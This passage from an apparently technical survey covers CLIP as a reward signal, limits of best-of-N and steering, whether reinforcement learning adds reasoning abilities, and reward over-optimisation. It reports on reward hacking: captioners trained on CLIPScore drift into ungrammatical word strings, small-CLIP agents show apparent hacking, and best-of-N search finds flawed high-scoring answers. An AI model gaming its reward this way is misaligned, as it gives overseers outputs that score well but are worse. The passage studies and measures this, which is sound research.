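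CLIP learned to pick out each image's own caption from the 32,768 in a batch. Most of the other captions describe something else, so recognising the main objects is usually enough. Suppose a photograph of a horse eating grass has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with every other caption in the batch. After CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100, the loss for this image is 0.00007. CLIP could give "the grass is eating the horse" the same vector as the true caption without increasing the loss, because that sentence is not in the batch. If it were in the batch, the two captions would tie and the loss would rise to 0.69.

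Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that web data rarely contain such near-duplicates, so training does little to make CLIP represent word order. They had several models match captions from two standard collections to their images. Most models lost little accuracy when the words of the captions were shuffled. They also did well when the captions were intact but the images had been cut into pieces and rearranged.

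The same argument applies to counts, since a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in a number. Captions rarely contain negation at all, because people seldom describe what is missing from a photograph. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation.

### Tests of relations and attributes

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark called ARO, in which a model sees an image and must choose between a correct caption and one with two parts swapped. It has 23,937 cases about relations, such as "the dog is behind the tree", and 28,748 about attributes, such as "the black jacket and the blue sky". CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would score 50%. When CLIP had to pick the original COCO caption from a set that also included four reordered versions of it, it was right 46% of the time,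 compared with 20% for guessing.

They then fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar-looking images added to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, 71% on attributes and 86% on the COCO ordering test. These gains probably overstate what it learned about images. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that models with no access to the image could outperform the best vision-language models on the composition benchmarks then in use. A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" just because the sentence is odd. When they retested published improvements with more plausible wrong captions, the improvements were much smaller.

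A stricter design uses two images and two captions, with each caption fitting only one image. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 such sets. Under its group score, a model passes a set only if it matches both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions. In a small subset where the two images came from the same series, people passed 91.3% of the sets and CLIP passed none.

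Random scores would pass one set in six, so CLIP did worse than chance. We would expect this if the two captions had almost the same vector, because the caption that scored slightly higher on one image would tend to score higher on the other too, and the model would fail the set.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, applied this design to newer encoders. Their test has 4,000 sets of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, and the two captions in a set contain the same elements in different combinations. They scored each encoder first by the usual cosine and then by matching phrases to parts of the image:

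1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops.
2. Divide the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. Find the crop with the highest cosine for each phrase.
4. Average these cosines.

The table gives group scores in percent. The last four columns break down the result of phrase matching.

| Encoder | Usual cosine | Phrase matching | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
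|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

With the usual cosine similarity, every encoder scores below chance, and the largest ones are no better than the small ones. Phrase matching changes no weights, so its large gains on colour and material show that the encoders already encode these properties. The information gets lost when one vector must represent the whole scene. Size and quantity stay near or below chance even with phrase matching, perhaps because a crop of one object doesn't show its relative size or how many objects there are.

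The scores may be lower because simple computer-generated scenes are unlike most web photographs. But the base Perception Encoder also did no better than CLIP on the swapped captions of BiVLC, a test built from COCO (13.4% versus 13.7%).

Miranda and colleagues also trained a small network to compare the frozen encoders' vectors for image patches and words. This raised CLIP from 1.4% to 15.1% on the computer-generated scenes and the Perception Encoder from 8.5% to 30.0%. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights while still comparing images and text by cosine similarity reached only 1.9%, and NegCLIP scored 1.8%.

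### How much a mistake costs

When CLIP scores steer a language model, both the sign and the size of the score difference between a right and a wrong caption matter. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed one detail at a time in human-written captions and compared CLIP's scores before and after. The last column of the table shows how strongly the average difference would favour the true caption in a reward-tilted distribution with β = 100.

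| Detail changed | True caption scores higher | Average difference in cosine | Factor at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 95.5% | 0.037 | 40 |
| Colour | 82.7% | 0.015 | 4.5 |
| Number | 66.5% | 0.004 | 1.5 |

If the frozen model assigns "three people" twice the probability of the correct "four people", CLIP's average correction for a wrong count is too weak to reverse the order. Raising β would strengthen the correction but also amplify every other quirk of the score.

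SigLIP did much worse on this test. Even when the altered caption named a different object, it scored the true caption higher only 46.6% of the time. The paper suggests that the gap arises because SigLIP's training judges each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP's training ranks the captions in a batch against each other. But SigLIP classifies images well, which requires telling objects apart, so the result may partly reflect the test's set-up. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports strong results for SigLIP on Winoground. SigLIP 2 did better than SigLIP on the altered captions but still trailed CLIP.

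SigLIP 2 is nevertheless a leading image encoder for use inside larger models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), its variants take the top nine places. That ranking measures how well a language model can use the encoder's output to answer questions and write captions. An encoder can work very well for this and still give a poor reward when its output is reduced to a single cosine similarity.

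### Counts, negation and names

ESPER's mistakes resemble the gaps that these tests reveal. When asked how many people were sitting at a table, it wrongly answered three. Yu and colleagues describe this as a bias in visual counting, which CLIP's reward would have done little to correct.

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) addresses counting directly. It adds a second loss for images with a known number of objects, which compares the true caption with a copy that has the wrong number. As *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication, writes it out, this loss is

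loss = −log σ(cosine with the true caption − cosine with the wrong-number caption)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train ordinary reward models, except that a correct count replaces the human preference. The retrained CLIP was clearly better than the public version on 540 images of two to ten objects.

Negation is harder to represent with a cosine. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested models' handling of negation on 79,000 examples in 18 variations and found that they often performed at chance. A caption such as "a park without a dog" may therefore earn a high reward for a picture of a dog in a park.

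*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding the word "not" moves CLIP's text vector by about 31% of its length, in a similar direction for different objects. But the shift hardly changes how images that contain the object score relative to images that don't. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of captions with negations. *Not Just What's There* warns that such fine-tuning can damage CLIP's other abilities and adds a separate module for negation instead.

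ESPER also made an error on a photograph of a monk carrying an umbrella under a clear sky. It described clear weather when prompted for a caption, but rain when prompted for a blog post or a social media post. Umbrellas and rain often appear together in web captions, so CLIP probably gives "rain" a fairly high score here. The choice between clear weather and rain would then depend on which one GPT-2 gives a higher probability in each style.

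A CLIP reward works poorly for rare names. On news photographs, ESPER scored slightly higher than an older captioner trained on news images and captions by two measures of word overlap. By CIDEr, which gives rare words more weight, ESPER scored 4.6 and the older captioner scored 12.2. Yu and colleagues explain that CLIP never encountered most of the many proper nouns in news captions, so the reward could not teach ESPER to use them. Training ESPER's adapter on real news captions raised its CIDEr score to 15.7.

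Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A captioner rewarded by CLIP could get a higher reward by repeating the words on a sign instead of describing the scene. CLIP's text input is also limited to 77 tokens, so anything in a caption past that limit doesn't affect the reward.

### Captioners trained on CLIP's score

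Training a captioner directly on CLIP's score shows what the score rewards when nothing else constrains the text. This training updates the captioner's weights, so it is not steering a frozen model, but the reward is the same.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, first trained a captioner on COCO in the ordinary way, then continued with reinforcement learning under different rewards. The last column of the table shows how often CLIP, given only the caption, ranked the right image first.

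| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr as reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore as reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

When CLIPScore was the only reward, captions included more detail but became ungrammatical. One described planes parked in fog outside a terminal and ended "motion position area motionn". Human-written captions led CLIP to the right image only 29.5% of the time, less often than the ungrammatical captions did. Because CLIP also ranks the images, this result shows how well the captions suit CLIP, and only indirectly how informative they are to people.

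To fix the captions' grammar, Cho and colleagues added a second reward. They created ungrammatical captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained a two-layer network on top of CLIP's text encoder to distinguish them from real captions. The combined reward was twice the CLIPScore plus the network's probability that the caption was grammatical. CIDEr rose to 71.0, and the captions kept most of their gain in detail.

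People preferred these captions to those of the CIDEr-trained model by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to those of the ordinary captioner by 49.0% to 41.8%. Their largest advantage over the ordinary captioner was in describing attributes (57.2% to 36.8%), and the two were almost equal in describing relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). This fits CLIP's weakness on relations, although the study used only 50 images.

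Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, kept the text readable without a grammar reward. Their method, DiCO, is a form of DPO in which CLIP replaces the human labeller. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and CLIP's favourite becomes the winner y⁺. With p for the original captioner and q for the one in training, the loss is

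loss = −log σ( (1/β) × [ log(q(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − Σ wᵢ log(q(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ)) ] )

The sum runs over the four losing captions. Their weights wᵢ add up to one and are largest for the captions that score furthest below the winner. Because the loss depends on probabilities relative to the original captioner, it discourages large departures from that captioner's language. Moratelli and colleagues used β = 5 in this notation.

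They compared DiCO with reinforcement learning without that tie. They also tried PAC-S, a metric like CLIPScore that matches human judgments of captions more closely. They used a trained classifier to check the grammar.

| Method | Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Grammatical captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.865 | 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | PAC-S | 51.1 | 0.805 | 72.6% |
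| DiCO | CLIPScore | 82.6 | 0.837 | 95.4% |
| DiCO | PAC-S | 89.1 | 0.812 | 94.3% |

Reinforcement learning on CLIPScore produced the highest CLIPScore in the table, but its captions were almost never grammatical. DiCO scored only 0.028 lower. Changing the reward from CLIPScore to PAC-S also prevented much of the damage by itself, so both the reward and the optimisation method matter. The comparison does not isolate the effect of DiCO's tie to the original captioner, because DiCO differs from the reinforcement-learning baseline in other ways too.

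In a study of 1,000 COCO images, people judged which caption would be more helpful to someone who could not see the picture. They chose captions from DiCO, which was trained with PAC-S, over those from Cho and colleagues' model, which was trained with a grammar reward, 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half. DiCO did about as well as BLIP-2, a much larger captioning model.

### CLIP as a reward for agents

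CLIP's score worked better as a reward for agents in simulated environments. There, the roles of image and text are reversed, because the text is a fixed goal and the agent acts to change the image.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot using the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of its current view and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. The robot learned five of eight tasks with 100% success, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish these poses. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for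 this robot because it has round feet.

On kneeling, the only task used to compare encoder sizes, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with the largest CLIP model and 0% with each of three smaller ones. Agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with size, but this gradual improvement led to a sudden change in what the robot could learn. Realism also mattered. The robot succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. One of the researchers judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

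Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. They applied a softmax to CLIP's scores for the goal and a set of other goals, then gave a reward of 1 if the goal's probability passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rewards became more accurate as the CLIP model grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the agents trained on them did better. The wording of the goal also had a significant effect, with descriptive prompts such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" working better than "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and seldom give instructions.

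Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe the humanoid experiments in *VLM-RM*. They report behaviour that looked like reward hacking with smaller CLIP models but disappeared with larger ones. They leave open how well the reward would hold up under stronger optimisation.

One likely reason for the contrast with captioning is that a simulator limits the images an agent can produce. A robot can only take poses that its body allows, while a captioner can output any string of words. A threshold also removes the incentive to keep raising the score once the agent reaches the goal. None of these tasks depended heavily on word order, which Miranda and colleagues found that larger encoders handled no better when scored by cosine.

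Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the scores that three image-text and video-text models gave over the course of expert demonstrations of robot-arm tasks. A useful reward would rise steadily as the task neared completion, but these scores were very noisy. The researchers therefore used such scores only to encourage varied behaviour in an early phase of training, then switched to a hand-written reward.

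### What now replaces or supplements CLIP

One alternative is to retrain CLIP as a reward model. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* does this with a low-rank adapter, and PSRD, described earlier, uses a vision-language model's own judgments. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) instead trains such encoders to also match individual noun phrases to an image. These scorers remain small and fast.

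Another alternative is a reward model built on a vision-language model, such as MRGD's, which avoids CLIP's length limit. But MRGD's success in reducing invented objects is little evidence that it gets counts or relations right. MRGD also uses an object detector, which recognises only the kinds of object it has learned and does not identify relations.

Language models can also be used as judges. Moratelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score pairs of captions by comparing them with human-written ones. Its scores mostly matched their human raters' judgments of which system was better, but it was not given the images, so this method needs reference captions. Baumli and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer whether an agent had completed its task. Questions can be written to check a count or a relation directly, which isn't possible with a single cosine.

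How well the model perceives the image still limits how accurate its answers can be. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA and the CLIP model that supplies its image input. CLIP identified which of two objects was in a picture 83% to 87% of the time, but scored only 61.6% on attributes and 60.2% on relations. The larger LLaVA model correctly answered 84% to 91% of yes-or-no questions about objects, but only about 56% of questions on attributes and relations. When Jing and colleagues gave its language model a written list of the objects instead of the image, it answered over 99% of the object questions correctly. When they wrote out the attributes and relations as well, it scored 75% on attributes and 84% on relations.

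LLaVA is an old model, and current vision-language models probably make better judges. They also need far more compute than CLIP, which can score hundreds of candidate words at every step of a caption. A practical compromise is to narrow the candidates with a lightweight score like CLIP's and use the stronger judge only to compare the last few complete captions.

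## What a frozen model can be steered to produce

Best-of-N can only return answers that the frozen model samples, even with a perfect reward. What steering can produce therefore depends on coverage, which is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the desired outputs.

### The N-fold limit on best-of-N

Best-of-N can raise the probability of any output at most N-fold. To prove this, let p be the frozen model's probability for an output y:

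1. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y.
2. All N draws miss y with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one of them is y with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. That probability is at most N × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

The proof does not depend on the reward, so a better reward model cannot raise the limit. The same argument works for a set of outputs, such as all the correct answers to a question, if p is their total probability. With a perfect reward, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, so its success rate is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

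Suppose correct answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000. An even chance of sampling at least one requires (0.9999)ᴺ = 0.5, which gives N = log 0.5 / log 0.9999, or about 6,900 samples. A 95% chance takes about 30,000. Best-of-64 would succeed 0.64% of the time.

Tilting the frozen model's distribution by reward can make rare answers common. If the model answers correctly about once in 10,000 samples, and correct answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, tilting with β = 9.2 gives the correct ones about half the total probability, because exp(9.2) is about 10,000. Sampling from the tilted distribution is difficult, but methods that score unfinished text can sometimes do it with far less sampling than methods that score only complete answers.

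### Keeping good beginnings

Suppose a correct solution has four steps, and the frozen model gets each step right one time in ten if the earlier ones are right. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) makes the general point that if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. Finding a correct solution by sampling complete ones takes 10,000 attempts on average, while a search that can recognise a correct step, like the bit-by-bit checking described earlier, needs only about 40 attempts at single steps.

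Refinement benefits similarly. Energy-Based Decoding, which greatly improved base models' answers, keeps the beginning of a response and rewrites the rest. If the first three steps are right and it rewrites from the fourth, the new ending is correct one time in ten.

Both methods need a score that rises before the solution is complete. If the reward stays at 0 until the whole solution is right, all wrong solutions get the same score. Refinement then accepts every rewrite, including those that discard correct steps, and each rewrite has about the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being right as a fresh sample. An exact value function would avoid this problem, since the chance of success rises tenfold with each correct step. But a value function has to learn from successes, and 10,000 training samples would contain only one success on average.

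Even a perfect reward cannot help token-level steering if a needed token is outside the frozen model's top k, unless a different wording leads to the same answer. Lin and Zhang's GGRO avoids this limit at the positions where it intervenes, but the frozen model still has to write a good continuation after the inserted token.

### What a shift of the hidden state can reach

Shifting the last hidden state can change the logit of every token, but it cannot change them all independently. If h is the hidden state, u the steering vector, and W and b the weights and biases of the final layer, the next-token probabilities are

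softmax(W(h + u) + b)

Adding a steering vector u to the final hidden state changes the logits by Wu, where W is the unembedding matrix. In Llama 3 8B, u has only 4,096 entries, which must determine the changes to all of the roughly 128,000 logits. The reward-tilted distribution may therefore need a combination of changes that no steering vector produces.

The earlier example with a two-number hidden state and the candidates "ball", "cat" and "frisbee" shows how severe this can be. Only the second number affects the probabilities, and raising it by s gives "cat" a probability of

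0.3 / (0.6 × exp(−s) + 0.3 + 0.1 × exp(s))

The probability of "cat" is largest when exp(s) = √6, where it equals 0.38. A larger s shifts probability toward "frisbee" and a smaller one toward "ball". If "cat" were the only correct word, tilting could bring its probability close to 1, but no steering vector could raise it above 0.38.

"Cat" is stuck because its row of W lies exactly halfway between the other two rows. With thousands of dimensions, few tokens are likely to be this constrained, but many exact combinations of probabilities remain unreachable. Entesari and colleagues therefore aim for the closest reachable distribution, as measured by KL(q ‖ q⋆).

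### Rare abilities and missing knowledge

A model may fail at a task because it seldom uses an ability it has, or because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Steering is much better suited to the first problem. Wang and colleagues argue that base models' poor benchmark scores may reflect a tendency to continue the prompt as well as a lack of knowledge.

A language model can have an ability that it rarely uses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt with random sampling, and it solved each of them within 64 attempts.

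A low probability of success is not enough to tell which problem a model has. Suppose the correct answer is a four-digit code that was not in the model's training data. Random guessing is right 1 time in 10,000, so 6,900 samples again give an even chance of including the correct code. But the reward model can identify the code only if it already contains that information, so the information comes from the reward model, just as information about the image comes from CLIP when CLIP guides GPT-2.

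Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note that the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a language model can in principle produce any finite text. A more useful measure is what the model produces within a fixed number of samples. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that even this measure can mislead, because when there are few possible answers, enough attempts will produce a correct one by chance. Reading the model's reasoning helps to distinguish these lucky answers from real ability.

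### The dispute over reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, fine-tuning could produce outputs that steering cannot. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models whose reward is computed by a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, so errors in a learned reward model have little effect on the results.

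The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Best-of-k with a perfect reward has the same success rate, so a base model's pass@k is the highest success rate that selection can achieve with k of its samples.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) began the dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. The table shows the share of problems solved.

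| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training greatly improved the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

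They also read the reasoning to check that the base model was not just guessing. Of 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one valid solution. In a weaker test, on only two problems, they found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, produced a model in the same study that scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) applied distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and also found that distillation increased the number of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably.

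*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning struggles with the hardest problems. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per problem, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one answer succeeds only 0.08% of the time.

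Like best-of-N, training depends on rare successes. But each success can make similar solutions more probable, including on other problems, so the next success may come sooner. This is one reason longer training might find solutions that shorter training misses.

### What longer training found

NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. Wu and colleagues, whose team included several of ProRL's developers, later compared a newer version of the ProRL model with the base model, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. The ProRL model solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since even thousands of attempts can miss a very rare solution. But if the models were equally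 capable, chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses.

On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but the base model reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, ProRL still did better than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B solved none of a family of synthetic problems in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

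In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show how new solutions can form. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had learned. The model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

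The trained model had learned to merge steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the ordinary route from "bae" to "a" goes through "bc", but the trained model could turn "bae" into "a" directly. Merged steps became more common than ordinary ones only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change. Reinforcement learning did not reliably develop merged steps when the pretraining data contained few chains of consecutive reductions.

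Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems when given 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing complete solutions more probable. But the problems were hard because of the token limit. The untrained model had already learned all the basic rules and might have solved many of the problems with longer answers. Training gave it a shorter method built from steps it already had.

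Tasks with many rounds of action and feedback also favour reinforcement learning. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents kept their lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew. The base model gave each of the trained agent's actions a reasonable probability, but by the end of a successful run, the trained agent's probability for the whole run was typically about 10⁹⁹ (exp(228)) times the base model's. The base model may still reach the goal by other routes, so this ratio does not imply that it almost never succeeds.

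The trained agents' individual actions were no better on average. On a coding task, they chose the better action in 46.8% of all situations but 67.3% of those that followed a mistake. Their lead shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when they had only a few turns, probably because they had fewer chances to recover from mistakes.

### The position in 2026

Recent results still point in both directions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the versions from which their reinforcement learning started. It measured how much of each improvement came from finishing within the token limit, from answering more reliably, and from solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems lost in training, the last source added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked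 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up after further sampling and reading.

At 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. All the starting models had already learned long reasoning, mostly by distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

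*AuXSpec* (2026) reports that training a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs extended the range of problems it could solve much further. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model had solved.

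Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They found that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features very little, so the model improves most on problems that suit what it already knows. Training on hard problems can add new solutions, but long training makes the model forget how to solve easier problems. This forgetting can hide the gains in a well-practised subject such as mathematics, while the model has less to forget in an unfamiliar one.

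Other studies fit this account. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems stopped being solvable, which increasingly offset the gain. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise treats a fall in pass@k as a shift of probability between problems, which doesn't necessarily mean that the base model sets an absolute ceiling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

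The early claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is therefore too strong. Training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable where the base model is already capable, but where it is weak, long training can combine familiar steps into solutions that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. This inventiveness has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised accuracy on matrix-rank problems of a familiar type by 56 percentage points but lowered it by 30 points on problems that required a different approach. These comparisons used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they do not show what much larger training runs can achieve.

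A reward can confirm a fact only after the model has guessed it, so missing knowledge usually has to come from another source. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues added 20 worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the original model could solve, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

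Reinforcement learning can also make a model less suitable for steering by selection. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally, and training can eliminate those occasional successes. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a perfect scorer choosing among 256 answers would solve 69.1% of the new problems with the model before reinforcement learning and 63.9% with the model after it. A real scorer might have to find a single correct answer among 255 wrong ones.

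## When a higher score means worse text

Increasing N in best-of-N keeps raising the score, but it can make the returned text worse unless the reward is perfect. This is called over-optimisation. It can happen without any training, because a large enough search among the frozen model's own outputs will find outputs that the reward model overrates.

### The winner's curse

Suppose every answer the frozen model writes has a true quality of exactly 5. The reward model's score is 5 plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-N then returns the answer with the largest error. The winning score averages 6.0 with 4 samples, 6.8 with 16 and 8.2 with 1,000, but the chosen answer's true quality is always 5. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

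In this example extra search is useless but harmless. Answers normally differ in quality, and then some of a high score is real. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal curves, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the reward model's random error have equal variance, half of any lead in score is, on average, a lead in quality. When both standard deviations are 1, the winner of best-of-16 leads the average answer by about 2.5 in score and 1.25 in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it makes quality rise steadily with the score, so random error of this kind cannot explain a decline in quality.

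### Why quality itself can fall

Quality falls when the highest scores belong to flawed answers. Suppose the frozen model writes three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Frozen probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The reward model scores plain answers correctly and good answers somewhat too low, but one answer in a hundred is flawed and gets a higher score than any of them. Best-of-N therefore returns a flawed answer whenever the N samples include at least one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

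| N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

More search mainly finds good answers up to about 16 samples, and mostly flawed ones after that. The score rises throughout, so you can't detect the problem from the score alone.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as a realistic example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a strong search will then find answers far longer than any in that data. The ungrammatical captions that earned high CLIP scores are a similar failure.

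### The scaling laws of 2022

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring this decline precisely, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

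Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-N would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

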